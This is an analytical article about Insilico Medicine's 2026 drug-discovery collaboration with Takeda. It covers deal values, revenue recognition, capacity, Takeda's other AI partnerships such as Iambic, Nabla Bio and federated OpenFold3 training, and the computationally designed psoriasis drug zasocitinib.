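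Takeda will also be using a newer platform than the one behind rentosertib. Insilico designed that molecule around 2020, before it had the latest version of Nach01 or the AI agents that now run some of its software. The newer tools may well be better, but it is too early for patient trials of any drug they helped design to have shown this.

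## How the deal fits Insilico's business of licensing and partnerships

Takeda signed during an unusually busy year for Insilico. On its August earnings call, Insilico counted nine new deals in 2026 with a combined headline value of $7.3 billion, about two-thirds of everything it had signed since 2021. Wen counted 14 deals by July using a commercial database but found a similar total value, so the extra deals were probably small. The headline value of Takeda's deal is fairly modest for this group, but an unusually large share of the money should arrive early.

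### Three ways to earn money from a drug

In the simplest arrangement, licensing, Insilico discovers a drug candidate at its own expense, then sells another company the right to develop it. Stemline Therapeutics, for instance, licensed the cancer drug ISM9682 and made a milestone payment when the first patient took it. Insilico bears the whole cost if it never finds a good molecule, but a buyer can inspect a finished candidate and will usually pay more for it. Zhavoronkov said on the call that a sale takes six to nine months from first presentation to signature.

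In co-development deals, Insilico sells part of the rights to a drug and keeps the rest. Its partner for ISM8969, a Parkinson's disease candidate, is Hygtia Therapeutics, a new Chinese company that grew out of the Fosun group, according to Insilico's Hong Kong filing. Hygtia agreed to pay $10 million upfront and up to $56 million in milestones for half the rights, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico agrees on $66M deal to split rights for preclinical NLRP3 inhibitor*. Insilico runs the Phase 1 trial and Hygtia then takes over, according to Insilico's press release (2026).

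In a research collaboration, the partner signs before the drug exists. Insilico gets some money early, and the partner shares the risk that the research will fail. The partner usually gets the rights to whatever the research produces.

Insilico Medicine's half-year report lists the Takeda deal as a research collaboration, alongside its deals with Servier and SK Biopharmaceuticals. Insilico has not confirmed whether it keeps any rights to the molecules, but the milestones and royalties give it a financial stake in their success, unlike a contract laboratory, which would normally earn the same fee whether or not the drug worked.

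Zhavoronkov called licensing "our main business model going forward", and it is also more profitable than research collaborations. Insilico's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of earning it, rose from 84% to 90% in the first half of 2026. In its half-year report, Insilico attributes the rise to a larger share of pipeline development, which has higher margins than discovery services. The margins are probably higher because Insilico has already paid for a molecule by the time it licenses it, whereas in a research collaboration it still has to pay the chemists and contractors after signing. Takeda's $60 million should therefore leave less profit than the same sum from a licence.

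### The main deals of 2026

In this table, near-term money means the upfront payment plus any fees and early milestones that Insilico combined with it.

| Date | Partner | What Insilico sold | Near-term money | Headline value | Near-term share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Servier | Discovery of cancer drugs | Up to $32 million | Up to $888 million | 3.6% |
| 20 January | Hygtia | Half the rights to ISM8969 | $10 million | $66 million | 15% |
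| 27 January | Qilu | Design of drugs for heart and metabolic disease | Not disclosed | Over HK$931 million ($119 million) | – |
| 10 February | CMS | Work on at least two drugs for nervous-system and autoimmune disease | Up to "several tens of millions" of Hong Kong dollars per programme | Not disclosed | – |
| 29 March | Eli Lilly | Existing preclinical drugs, plus discovery of new ones | $115 million | About $2.75 billion | 4.2% |
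| June | SK Biopharmaceuticals | Discovery of drugs for neuroimmune disorders | Up to $18 million | Over $2.5 billion | Under 1% |
| 1–2 July | Takeda | Discovery of drugs across Takeda's therapeutic areas | About $60 million | About $600 million | 10% |

Lilly and SK account for more than 70% of the $7.3 billion, and Takeda for about 8%. But near-term money from the five deals with a disclosed dollar figure adds up to $235 million at most, and Takeda's share of that is about a quarter, second only to Lilly's. SK's deal has four times the headline value of Takeda's but less than a third as much near-term money.

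#### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Lilly's $115 million paid for new research and, according to Insilico Medicine's March filing, an exclusive worldwide licence to oral drugs already in preclinical development. Insilico has not disclosed how the payment was divided. If half was for the existing drugs, the research brought in about as much as Takeda's. Lilly also knew Insilico well, having worked with it since 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026).

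Some of the near-term figures also include money that isn't guaranteed. The Lilly and Hygtia figures are upfront payments, but the Servier and SK figures are maximums, and the Takeda figure includes milestone payments. If half of Takeda's $60 million depended on early milestones, the guaranteed part would be 5% of the deal's headline value, close to Lilly's 4%.

Headline values are also hard to compare. A contract that allows for more programmes has more possible milestones, so its headline value can be higher without the partner paying more at signing. The headline value of the Qilu deal may also include royalties, which the others exclude. In its January filing, Insilico Medicine mentions single-digit royalties in the same sentence as the total, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the total includes them.

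Research costs can also change what a payment is worth. Servier agreed to share them, according to Insilico Medicine's release (2026), so its smaller near-term payment may be worth more than it seems. In the CMS deal, research funding is the only payment Insilico disclosed in its February filing. Funding of HK$50 million per programme, for example, would be about $6.4 million. Insilico hasn't disclosed whether Takeda will pay any research costs on top of the $60 million.

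The table shows that Takeda is probably risking more money early on than SK or Servier, which makes its commitment more convincing than the headline values suggest. It doesn't show that Takeda has more confidence in Insilico than Lilly does.

#### What the Servier deal suggests about Takeda's

Servier's collaboration with Insilico is the closest match to Takeda's that has had time to produce results. Both of its projects have started and have a nominated target, according to Insilico Medicine's press release of 20 October, *英矽智能与施维雅达成首个研发里程碑，将获得里程碑付款* (2026). Insilico had also reached the first research milestone, nine and a half months after the collaboration was announced, and was due a payment from Servier. At the same pace, the Takeda collaboration would reach its first milestone in April 2027, or sooner if Takeda had already chosen its targets.

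The Servier terms also give a rough idea of how many programmes Takeda may be paying for. The Servier deal works out at $444 million in headline value and up to $16 million in near-term money per project. At those rates, Takeda's $600 million headline value would cover one or two programmes, and its $60 million in near-term money would cover nearly four. The estimates differ, but both suggest a small number of programmes.

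#### The Bora alliance

Two weeks after the Takeda announcement, Insilico announced an alliance with Bora Pharmaceuticals, a drug manufacturer listed in Taiwan. The alliance's value could exceed $2.5 billion "if fully implemented", according to Insilico's filing. But the companies had yet to negotiate and sign the definitive agreements. Until they do, Bora has no disclosed obligation to pay Insilico anything, so the alliance doesn't belong in the table.

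Insilico seems to have left the Bora deal out of its own $7.3 billion total too. The deals in the table add up to about $6.9 billion, and adding Bora's $2.5 billion would bring that to about $9.4 billion.

### The first-half results

Insilico made a profit of $35.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with a loss of $19.2 million a year earlier. Revenue rose from $27.5 million to $106.3 million, with 97% coming from drug discovery and pipeline development. In its half-year report, Insilico attributes the growth mainly to upfront payments. Software brought in only $2.7 million, although Insilico says it works with 14 of the world's 20 largest drug companies.

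Most of the half-year's revenue probably came from the Lilly deal. Clients in the United States accounted for $95.9 million, or 90%, and Lilly is the only American company in the table. If Lilly had paid its $115 million upfront payment in full by 30 June, Insilico must have counted at least $86 million of it as revenue, because it had only $29 million in customer payments that it had yet to earn. The payment would then have supplied between 81% and 90% of revenue. Without it, Insilico would have lost around $50 million or more, before allowing for any costs it would have saved.

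#### Did Takeda help?

Wen wrote in July that Insilico expected to make a profit after "cashing in" on its partnerships with Lilly, Takeda and SK. Lilly probably did contribute to that profit, but Takeda probably didn't, because Insilico announced the Takeda deal after the accounts closed on 30 June.

The accounts also divide revenue by client location. Clients in Japan brought in $264,000, less than in the first half of 2025. Takeda could have signed through a subsidiary in another country, but the half-year report treats the collaboration as a July event, so it probably added little to first-half revenue. SK can't have added much either, since all of Insilico's Korean clients together brought in less than $1 million.

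#### When Takeda's payments count as revenue

Under international accounting rules, Insilico can count a customer's payment as revenue only after it has done the work the customer paid for. Until then, the payment appears on the balance sheet as a contract liability, a record of work the company still owes. Insilico's contract liabilities rose from $2.1 million to $29.2 million during the half-year.

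Insilico recognised 99.5% of its first-half revenue "over time", meaning gradually as it fulfilled its contracts. Licence revenue can still be recognised quickly. The half-year report says revenue from upfront payments depends partly on how far the handover of a licensed drug has progressed, and handing over an existing molecule and its data may take only a few months. Takeda has bought research on molecules that Insilico still has to find, so revenue from this deal should take longer to recognise.

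As an example with invented amounts, suppose Takeda pays $36 million in July 2026 for 18 months of research, and Insilico does the work at a steady pace. By the end of December, Insilico has done a third of the work and can count $12 million as revenue. The other $24 million is a contract liability. If Insilico then earns a $6 million milestone payment after a year, when two-thirds of the work is done, under one common accounting treatment it would count $4 million as revenue at once and the remaining $2 million over the last six months.

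Accounting rules let Insilico count later milestone payments as revenue only once a large reversal of that revenue is highly unlikely. Few milestones for preclinical drugs would meet that test. Insilico can count royalties only once Takeda sells a drug.

Servier's deal shows how slowly such payments can become revenue. Insilico announced it on 4 January with up to $32 million in near-term payments. By 30 June, all French clients together had brought in $2.6 million, 8% of that sum. If Takeda's $60 million became revenue at the same rate, it would add only about $5 million in the second half of 2026. Insilico's full-year results, due by the end of March 2027, will be the first that can include any revenue from the Takeda deal.

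#### The outlook after June

An analyst asked on the August call whether the profit was a turning point. Zhavoronkov replied that Insilico tries not to give revenue or profit forecasts because it depends on licensing deals. He later said of the profitability, "Whether it is sustainable or not, time will tell".

Since then, Insilico has announced the Servier milestone. It has also signed a deal worth tens of millions of dollars with an unnamed AI laboratory to build models for biology, according to Yicai Global's *Insilico Jumps After Signing Deal to Develop Biology AI Models* (2026). The $29.2 million in contract liabilities should become revenue as Insilico does the work. Together, these make the second half look better than the Takeda deal alone would, but another payment the size of Lilly's would make a much bigger difference.

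### How much Insilico has collected

By 30 June, Insilico had realised $308 million of the $11 billion in its contracts, or 2.8%. That percentage is misleadingly low because two-thirds of the $11 billion comes from deals announced in 2026, some of them, including Takeda's, after 30 June. These deals added their full headline value to the total immediately but have had little or no time to produce milestone payments.

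A fairer comparison uses only the deals signed before 2026, which have a combined headline value of about $3.7 billion. If Lilly and Hygtia had paid their upfront sums by the end of June, at most $183 million of the $308 million came from those older deals, or about 5% of their headline value. Most of the rest depends on approvals and sales, which these drugs have not had time to reach, so 5% is a poor guide to what Insilico will eventually collect.

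Investors don't seem to expect anything close to the full $11 billion. Wen put Insilico's market value at about $3.38 billion in July. Subtracting its $585 million in cash and similar reserves leaves about $2.8 billion for everything else it owns, including rentosertib, its other drugs and its software. That is only a quarter of the $11 billion, even before subtracting the value of those assets.

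### Is licensing a repeatable business?

Leah Liu, Insilico's head of capital markets, said on the call that the company had turned licensing into "a serial, repeatable business". Most biotech companies have one or two drugs to license, so a good deal may be the only one they ever sign. Insilico keeps producing new candidates and can license them one after another. Yet the company warns in its half-year report that it has no "clear visibility" of future revenue.

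Liu's claim is well supported if it is about signing deals. By her count, Insilico has signed 16 significant deals since 2021, including nine in 2026. Some customers have also returned. Lilly expanded an existing relationship, and CMS agreed in July to a further collaboration on nervous-system disease (Insilico Medicine, *AI驱动加速研发合作持续深入*, 2026). A company disappointed by its first project would be unlikely to start another.

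Revenue has been much less regular. It fell from $85.8 million in 2024 to $56.2 million in 2025, a year that Wen describes as lacking any big licensing deals, then nearly doubled the 2025 total in just six months. (Wen also mentions a net loss of $352 million in 2025, which makes the business look worse than it was. Insilico had lost only $19.2 million by the middle of that year. Most of the rest was probably a non-cash charge from revaluing its preferred shares, which turned into ordinary shares when it listed.)

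Even repeatable deals can produce very uneven income. If Insilico signed an average of one very large licence a year, at random times, it would sign none in about 37% of years. With an average of two a year, it would sign none in about 14%. A company that gets most of its revenue from such deals could therefore have a bad year even if nothing went wrong in its research.

Insilico may also wait to sell some drugs. Zhavoronkov said that selling early could bring in even more revenue in the short term, but that he would rather hold some drugs back until several buyers compete for them. Insilico can afford to wait, since its operating expenses were $68 million in the first half and its reserves would last more than four years even with no revenue. Waiting could bring better prices, but it makes the timing of revenue even harder to predict.

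Takeda's deal should make Insilico's revenue a little more predictable. Research payments spread over a year or two are steadier than a single large licence payment, and milestones from several collaborations are unlikely to all arrive or fail at once. But $60 million is less than Insilico spends in six months, and part of it is conditional. Insilico would need several more collaborations of this size, or royalties from an approved drug, to have predictable revenue.

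### Whether Insilico has enough people

Each new collaboration also adds to Insilico's workload. On the call, Zhavoronkov said the company had more than 20 programmes with partners and more than 20 of its own. Insilico has 333 employees and consultants, or about eight per programme, including those in finance and sales. This figure excludes the outside contractors who do much of the laboratory work.

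Zhavoronkov told Fierce Biotech in July that the new deals had not put too much pressure on Insilico's capacity. The company had no plans for a large expansion. It was letting its workforce shrink as people left and using AI to do some of their work. He believes a company that can't automate certain processes isn't good at AI.

In its half-year report, however, Insilico attributes higher labour costs partly to an "increased headcount", and spending on salaries and benefits, excluding directors, rose 27% from a year earlier. Both accounts could be true if Insilico hired people in 2025 and let the number fall gradually in 2026. But the direct costs of earning revenue more than doubled, which Insilico says was because a larger volume of projects needed more staff, synthesis and testing. AI may let each person do more, but costs have still risen as Insilico takes on more work for partners.

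Insilico's output has kept up so far. In mid-October, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI 赋能分子胶研发* (2026), the company named its eleventh candidate of 2026, already a record for one year. But most of those programmes must have started before the 2026 deals, since Insilico usually takes 12 to 18 months to find a candidate. The extra work for Lilly, Servier, SK and Takeda will probably be heaviest in 2027. If Insilico becomes overstretched, the first sign may be slower programmes that year.

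Insilico will also have to divide its staff's time between Takeda's projects and its own. Zhavoronkov called the pain drug for Target Z "my absolute favorite program" and hopes drugs like it could make Insilico a trillion-dollar company. If a chemist can work on only one of two promising projects, Insilico has more to gain in the long run from the one it owns outright. The contract may protect Takeda with deadlines or staffing levels, but Insilico has not disclosed any.

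More automation could ease the pressure. Insilico set aside HK$282 million from its share offering to expand its automated laboratory, but it had spent less than HK$13 million of that by the end of June. Most of the benefit is therefore still to come, possibly too late for Takeda's first programmes.

### Laboratories in China

Yicai Global describes Insilico as based in Boston, with its core research and development in Shanghai. About $16.9 million of its $18.6 million in long-term assets is in mainland China. Its clients are mostly elsewhere, and mainland China accounted for only 4% of first-half revenue.

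The main attraction of this arrangement for Takeda is speed, some of which probably comes from fast Chinese laboratories rather than Insilico's software. Moving the work to another country might make it slower or more expensive, even with the same AI.

Insilico's drugs have reached American trials even though the company does research in China. The FDA cleared the cancer drug ISM3412 for human trials in April 2024. In July 2026, it gave another cancer drug, ISM6331, fast-track status, which is meant to speed up development and review. The ISM6331 trial includes patients in China and the United States. Takeda could therefore reasonably expect to test a drug from the collaboration in its main markets.

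The arrangement still leaves Insilico exposed to relations between China and the United States. It does most of its research in China and earned 90% of its first-half revenue from American clients. Trouble between the two governments could make it harder to find new customers or share data with existing ones. A large Japanese partner makes Insilico slightly less dependent on American clients, but its research still depends on China.

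Insilico has started to work outside China. In April 2026, it named ISM0387, a cancer drug, as its first candidate discovered and developed in the United Arab Emirates. This shows that the company can find a drug candidate there, but one is too few to show that it could move a whole portfolio there and work as quickly as in China. Insilico has not disclosed where it will do the work for Takeda, or whether Takeda has any say in the choice of laboratories.

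## How the deal fits Takeda's investments in AI

In the Insilico Medicine press release, Takeda's head of research, Chris Arendt, said the deal "supports Takeda's transition to an AI-native discovery model" that combines automation, robotics and generative AI. Takeda had been describing this plan since at least January 2026, when its R&D chief, Andy Plump, said in an interview in Fierce Biotech's *JPM26* (2026) that the company was redesigning its research around AI instead of adding AI to its existing methods.

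### What "AI-native" means in practice

In its latest half-year report, Takeda describes an "AI native" organisation as one that uses AI, automation and robotics at every step of research and development. Two research groups are trying this out. The AI Research Accelerator (AI Rx) has small teams that make decisions quickly and work with outside partners on a limited set of drug programmes. The other, Discovery Automation & Robotics, automates experiments.

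Takeda wants to build a loop in which a model predicts which molecules or experiments are most promising, automated equipment tests them, and the results improve the next predictions. Insilico works in much the same way. Takeda also has its own machine-learning researchers, led by Yves Fomekong Nanfack. According to Takeda's recruitment page *Labs of Tomorrow*, their models help to screen and design both small molecules and biologics (drugs produced by living cells, such as antibodies). So Takeda already did some AI chemistry of its own when it signed with Insilico.

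It is hard to tell how far the change has gone. Takeda calls the two groups a prototype and has not disclosed its AI budget, how many people work in the groups or how many drug programmes they have.

#### Progress since July

The most specific AI result in the half-year report is that an AI system wrote the first draft of one IND application in about three hours, compared with the usual 100 or so. Takeda now uses the system, which an outside company owns, for 14 programmes. Takeda doesn't name the supplier, but it may be Weave Bio. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Takeda, Weave Bio collaborate on AI-driven automation in drug development* reported a collaboration between the two companies in September. The draft saved about 97 hours, or two and a half weeks of one person's work, though staff still have to check it. That is useful, but it hardly shortens a drug development process that takes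 more than ten years.

Takeda also used AI to reformulate an existing drug for a rare disease so it could try the drug in a much more common condition. Treating that condition with the old formulation would have been impractical, but the new one might need only one vial and about two minutes. In manufacturing research, the company hopes to shorten some tasks from months to weeks.

None of these examples is a new molecule from AI Rx, which is unsurprising for a new group. The part of the plan closest to Insilico's work therefore has no public results yet. In its report, Takeda mentions AI partnerships but doesn't name Insilico or report any progress on their collaboration.

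#### Two opinions of Takeda's AI

Zhavoronkov told Fierce Biotech that he ranked Takeda among the three drug companies best at AI, along with Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly. He thought Takeda was probably underestimating its own ability. Takeda and Lilly are both paying his company, so his praise is weak evidence of their skill at AI.

Arendt was more modest two weeks before the announcement. In BioCentury's *This AI moment* (2026), he compared the work to gutting and rebuilding an old house while living in it. Takeda still had to refit its data systems to connect every laboratory instrument. He also complained about slow purchasing, because a new supplier's technology could be obsolete if Takeda took six months to onboard the supplier. Zhavoronkov expects Insilico's lead in chemistry to last at least 18 months, so a six-month delay could use up a third of it.

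#### A change of leadership

Julie Kim became Takeda's chief executive in June 2026. Three months later, Andy Plump, the head of R&D, announced that he would retire in June 2027 (Masson, 2026, *Takeda’s long-term R&D head announces exit after major pipeline reorganization*). He will lead R&D until Takeda names a successor. Plump joined in 2015 and built a large network of partnerships with young biotech companies (Jensen, 2026, *Andy Plump, architect of Takeda’s R&D overhaul, to retire next year*). Takeda was therefore regularly buying research from outside well before the Insilico deal.

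Plump's successor will probably be in charge by the time Insilico has a first candidate ready, and may have different priorities. In 2024 Takeda cut the types of drug it develops from more than ten to four, and in 2025 it gave up one of those, cell therapy, including a platform it had acquired four years earlier. The remaining three are small molecules, biologics and antibody-drug conjugates. A small-molecule programme with Insilico therefore looks safe from that sort of cut, but a new R&D head could still lose interest in a particular disease.

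### Takeda's other AI partnerships

pharmaphorum's *Takeda signs $1.7bn AI alliance with Iambic* lists Arzeda, nference and CytoReason among Takeda's earlier AI partners. Three newer arrangements are more useful for understanding the Insilico deal.

#### Nabla Bio: designing proteins

Nabla Bio, a biotech company in the Boston area, first worked with Takeda in 2022 and signed a second agreement in October 2025. Nabla Bio (2025) put the upfront and research payments in the "double-digit millions" of dollars, with more than $1 billion possible if the work succeeds. Its AI system, the Joint Atomic Model (JAM), designs antibodies and other proteins to bind to a chosen target. Nabla says it takes three to four weeks to get from a design to a laboratory test, according to a Reuters report (Choudhury, 2025).

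Plump told Fierce Biotech that Nabla had saved a Takeda antibody project. The antibody's molecules clumped together when Takeda tried to make it in larger amounts, and changing the formulation didn't help. Takeda was about to end the project when Nabla proposed several new molecules with the same desired properties. Takeda made them, which solved the problem. Plump said Takeda could "never in a million years" have found the answer by traditional methods.

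This is better evidence than most praise for AI partners because Takeda had already tried to solve the problem itself. But Plump said such cases were rare, and the antibody had not reached human trials. Nabla expected the first human data on any of its AI-designed molecules between late 2026 and late 2027.

#### Iambic: small molecules and a structure model

Takeda's agreement with Iambic, a San Diego company founded in 2020, is the most similar to Insilico's. Iambic (2026) announced in February that it would work on "a select set of high-priority small molecule programs", starting in oncology and in gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease. Takeda makes undisclosed upfront, research and technology access payments. Success-based payments could exceed $1.7 billion, and Iambic would also get royalties. Reuters' *Takeda deepens AI drug discovery push with $1.7 billion Iambic deal* (2026) gives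 that figure as the value of the whole partnership, but Iambic applies it only to the success-based payments.

Takeda also gets to use NeuralPLexer, Iambic's model for predicting how a protein and a small molecule fit together. It predicts the three-dimensional positions of the atoms in both from the protein's amino acid sequence and the molecule's chemical structure. Predicting them together matters because a protein can change shape when a molecule binds to it. A pocket that looks closed in the empty protein may open, and a chemist who had only the empty structure might miss it.

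If the predicted structure shows an unfilled gap beside a molecule, a chemist could add a small group of atoms to fill it, which might make the molecule bind more tightly. But a good predicted fit doesn't guarantee tight binding, and the structure doesn't show whether the molecule is toxic or how long it stays in the body. Iambic has a separate model, Enchant, for predicting results from laboratory and human studies.

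Tom Miller, Iambic's chief executive, described the deal as a mix of "tech deployment and involved drug discovery" in Fierce Biotech's *Takeda inks $1.7B AI drug discovery deal with Iambic Therapeutics*. Takeda can therefore use NeuralPLexer on projects that don't involve Iambic, and could benefit from the deal even if none of the joint programmes produced a drug.

#### OpenFold3: training on private data

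OpenFold3 is an openly available model for the same task as NeuralPLexer. Its developers tried to reproduce Google's AlphaFold3, though some differences remain, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

Models of this kind learn from structures measured in the laboratory. Drug companies own thousands of unpublished structures, which often show the sort of molecule a chemist would want to design, but no company wants to give these to a competitor. In October 2025, Takeda joined a group that trains OpenFold3 on such data without pooling it, as the Berlin company Apheris announced in *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025). The other members were AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex and Bristol Myers Squibb.

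The method is federated learning, which usually works like this:

1. Every company receives an identical copy of the model.
2. Each company trains its copy on its own structures, on computers it controls.
3. Each company sends back the changes to the model's internal numbers, called weights, but keeps the structures.
4. A central server averages the changes and sends everyone the improved model, and the process repeats.

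Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. Company A trains on 4,000 structures and ends up with 0.56, while company B trains on 2,000 and ends up with 0.53. If the server counts A's result twice as heavily because A has twice as much data, the new weight is 0.55. A real model has a huge number of weights, but the server can average each one this way without seeing any structures. An attacker might still be able to work out something about the data from the changes in the weights, so federated systems often combine or disguise those changes first.

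(Choudhury describes the group as training models on "shared data". The companies share what the model learns, but the data stays where it is.)

Each of the five companies used several thousand structures, and the joint training took less than ten weeks, according to Apheris' *Federated Learning*. Apheris' *Federated Network* claims that the resulting model beat every public model the company tested and every version trained on only one member's data. Apheris sells the technology, so it has an interest in a good result, but the claim is plausible because the members together had far more relevant data than any one of them. However, the model predicts static structures, while real proteins move and are surrounded by water.

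The project gives Takeda a better tool but no advantage over the other members, who get the same model. One of them, Bristol Myers Squibb, also makes the main competitor to Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib.

#### The terms side by side

The table also includes BridGene, which isn't mainly an AI company but supplies Takeda with small molecules too. *Bridgene’s signs $770M Takeda immunology, neurology deal* (Carey, 2025) reports that BridGene uses chemoproteomics, a laboratory method for finding which proteins in a cell a molecule binds to.

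| Partner | What Takeda gets | Early payments | Largest figure disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridGene, February 2025 | Small molecules for immunology and neurology | Not disclosed | $770 million |
| OpenFold3 group, October 2025 | A jointly trained structure model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Nabla Bio, October 2025 | Designed proteins | Tens of millions of dollars | Over $1 billion |
| Iambic, February 2026 | Small molecules and use of NeuralPLexer | Not disclosed | Over $1.7 billion |
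| Insilico, July 2026 | Drug candidates across Takeda's therapeutic areas | About $60 million, including some milestones | About $600 million |

The figures in the last column add up to about $4.1 billion, and nearly all of it depends on success. Takeda paid almost that much upfront for zasocitinib alone.

### Zasocitinib, a drug designed with computers

Zasocitinib is a once-daily pill for psoriasis, a disease in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on signals between immune cells. TYK2 has three close relatives, and drugs that also block those can cause serious side effects, so the chemists needed a very selective molecule.

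The American biotech company Nimbus designed zasocitinib with Schrödinger, a chemistry software company that had helped found Nimbus. Their main computational tool was a physics simulation of the same kind as Insilico's Alchemistry, which let the chemists rank many possible molecules on a computer and make only the most promising. Zasocitinib binds to a regulatory part of TYK2 instead of the part that carries out the enzyme's chemical reaction, which is much the same in all four related enzymes.

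On top of the $4 billion upfront, Takeda would owe another $1 billion if annual sales reached $4 billion, and $1 billion more if they reached $5 billion. The upfront payment was about 67 times the near-term payments in the Insilico deal.

#### Trial results

Takeda first compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. The Phase 3 trials met their main goals and all 44 ranked secondary ones, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib*.

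In June 2026, Takeda reported the results of a harder test, a direct comparison with Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, the first drug to block TYK2 (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that after 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, a difference of about one patient in five. The side effects were similar.

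Takeda reports on its Phase 3 results page that 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib had side effects or other medical problems, compared with 46.9% on placebo and 50.5% on apremilast. The most common were colds and other respiratory infections, and acne. Serious problems occurred in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast. Takeda describes the drug as generally well tolerated and found no new safety concerns.

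As of early December 2026, zasocitinib isn't approved. The US Food and Drug Administration is due to decide by mid-March 2027, and the European Medicines Agency is also reviewing it. Takeda has also finished a Phase 2 trial of the drug in ulcerative colitis. More patients went into remission on zasocitinib than on placebo, but the difference was statistically significant at only one of the two doses, and that result was "nominal", so it doesn't count as a formal pass.

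Some analysts expect zasocitinib sales of up to $5 billion a year if regulators also approve it for other diseases. Sotyktu is a reason for caution, since it sold only $291 million worldwide in 2025, its third full year on the market. Zasocitinib is clearly better than Sotyktu at clearing skin, but it still has to win patients from established injections.

#### Does it count as AI-designed?

Some lists of AI-discovered drugs include zasocitinib, and others leave it out. The disagreement is mostly about what AI means.

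The case for including it is that without the software, chemists would have had to make and test far more molecules. It seems arbitrary to exclude a drug because its designers got accurate predictions from physics instead of a neural network. Most "AI" drug companies, including Insilico and Iambic, also use physics in their platforms.

One argument against calling zasocitinib AI-designed is that physics simulation differs from machine learning. A simulation calculates forces between atoms from equations that people wrote, while a machine-learning model finds patterns in data, and a generative model also proposes molecules. In the zasocitinib programme, chemists played a much larger part in deciding what to try than they would with a generative model. Drug companies have used computer simulation for decades, so if zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, many older drugs might have to count as well.

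Zasocitinib is more accurately described as "computationally designed" than "AI-designed". Takeda's half-year report discusses the drug at length but doesn't mention it among the company's four uses of AI. The definition matters more to Insilico, because zasocitinib entered Phase 3 long before rentosertib, so Insilico's claim to the first Phase 3 trial depends on the word "generative".

The label matters less for judging Takeda's decision to hire Insilico. Zasocitinib shows that careful computational chemistry can help produce a better drug for a target that a competitor reached first, and Takeda probably wants the same from Insilico. The drug supports using physics to improve molecules, but it isn't evidence that generative models find better starting points. It is also only one example, chosen here because it succeeded.

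### Patent expiries and cost cuts

Takeda's revenue was 2.4 trillion yen in the six months to September 2026, down 1% after adjusting for exchange rates. American sales of Vyvanse, its attention deficit drug, fell by 56% as generics spread. Sales of Trintellix, an antidepressant, have kept growing, but Takeda expects generics in the United States from December 2026.

Entyvio, Takeda's drug for inflammatory bowel disease, is a much bigger concern. It brings in more than $6 billion a year, over a fifth of Takeda's revenue, and pharmaphorum expects its patents to expire later this decade. Takeda's recent launches and zasocitinib together bring in only 4% of revenue so far, though that share should rise. The narcolepsy drug Orzeyful and the blood cancer drug Mimrylo were approved in the summer of 2026.

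While investing in AI, Takeda plans to cut about 4,500 jobs in the year to March 2027, including 634 at its American headquarters, according to Fierce Pharma's *Takeda, slimming down for 'new era,' plots 4,500 layoffs in latest restructuring* (2026). The restructuring will cost about 170 billion yen ($1.07 billion) and should save more than 200 billion yen a year by the 2028 financial year. Pandey and Mahatole of Reuters reported that the cuts affect less than 10% of the workforce and Takeda had about 2,200 open positions. Some research sites will close, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s ‘transformation program’ leaves 4,500 jobless* (2026), but Takeda has given few details.

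#### Why Insilico can't fill the Entyvio gap

At average speeds, a drug from the Insilico collaboration would reach the market between 2036 and 2039, long after Entyvio's patents expire and too late to offset these losses. Takeda is relying on its new and late-stage drugs for that. In October 2025, it also paid the Chinese company Innovent $1.2 billion in cash for rights to two cancer treatments, 20 times the near-term money in the Insilico deal.

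Insilico's work could help fill Takeda's next revenue gap. Drugs that Takeda launches in 2026 and 2027 will probably lose their patents in the late 2030s or around 2040, about when a successful Insilico drug might reach the market. Takeda has to start developing replacements now, while it is spending heavily on launches.

The cost cuts may make outside research more attractive, though Takeda hasn't connected the two. An in-house laboratory costs money every year whether or not it finds anything, while Takeda owes Insilico most of the payments only if a drug advances. The $60 million is also less than 5% of what Takeda hopes to save each year. But Kim told shareholders that the savings would go towards launches and late-stage drugs. Early research will have to compete for money, and outside programmes could be easier to stop than internal ones.

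### Insilico compared with Iambic

Two AI companies are now designing drugs for Takeda, probably small molecules in both cases. Both have their own access to laboratories, would earn milestone payments and royalties, and could be working on cancer or bowel disease. Takeda has not disclosed whether they share any targets.

The Iambic and Insilico deals seem to start at different points. Iambic is working on selected "high-priority" programmes, which suggests projects that Takeda had already begun or at least planned. Arendt hoped Iambic would speed them up "from early project start to IND". Insilico has to find molecules that meet agreed criteria, and Takeda may or may not have had anything to start from.

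Insilico's agreement also covers more diseases. It extends across Takeda's therapeutic areas, so it could include neuroscience and rare diseases, which Iambic's initial work doesn't. Insilico has a longer record too, with 13 candidates cleared for human trials. When Iambic signed with Takeda, it had one drug in early trials and was preparing two more, according to pharmaphorum.

Neither Iambic nor Insilico is clearly faster. BioPharma Dive reported that Iambic took its lead drug into human testing in less than two years. Insilico averages 13 months to reach a preclinical candidate, and about a year of IND-enabling studies brings its total to roughly the same. Iambic says it can design, make and test a batch of molecules every week, but the total time depends on how many batches it needs.

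Iambic's deal does more than Insilico's to make Takeda itself "AI-native", because Takeda's scientists get to use NeuralPLexer and will probably get better at using such models. Insilico has disclosed no similar access to Pharma.AI, so on the public terms Takeda is buying molecules from a company that uses AI. This fits Arendt's description only loosely, unless the Insilico projects run through AI Rx, which is meant to include outside partners. Neither company has confirmed that they do.

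#### Hedge, comparison or duplication

Takeda hasn't explained why it wants several suppliers. The obvious explanation is that nobody knows which AI platform will produce the best drugs, so it is safer not to depend on one. This works best if the suppliers have different weaknesses. Nabla designs proteins and BridGene starts from experiments in cells, so they add more variety than a second AI chemistry company does. Insilico and Iambic have different models and laboratories, but if Takeda gives both of them bad targets, both companies' drugs will fail in Phase 2.

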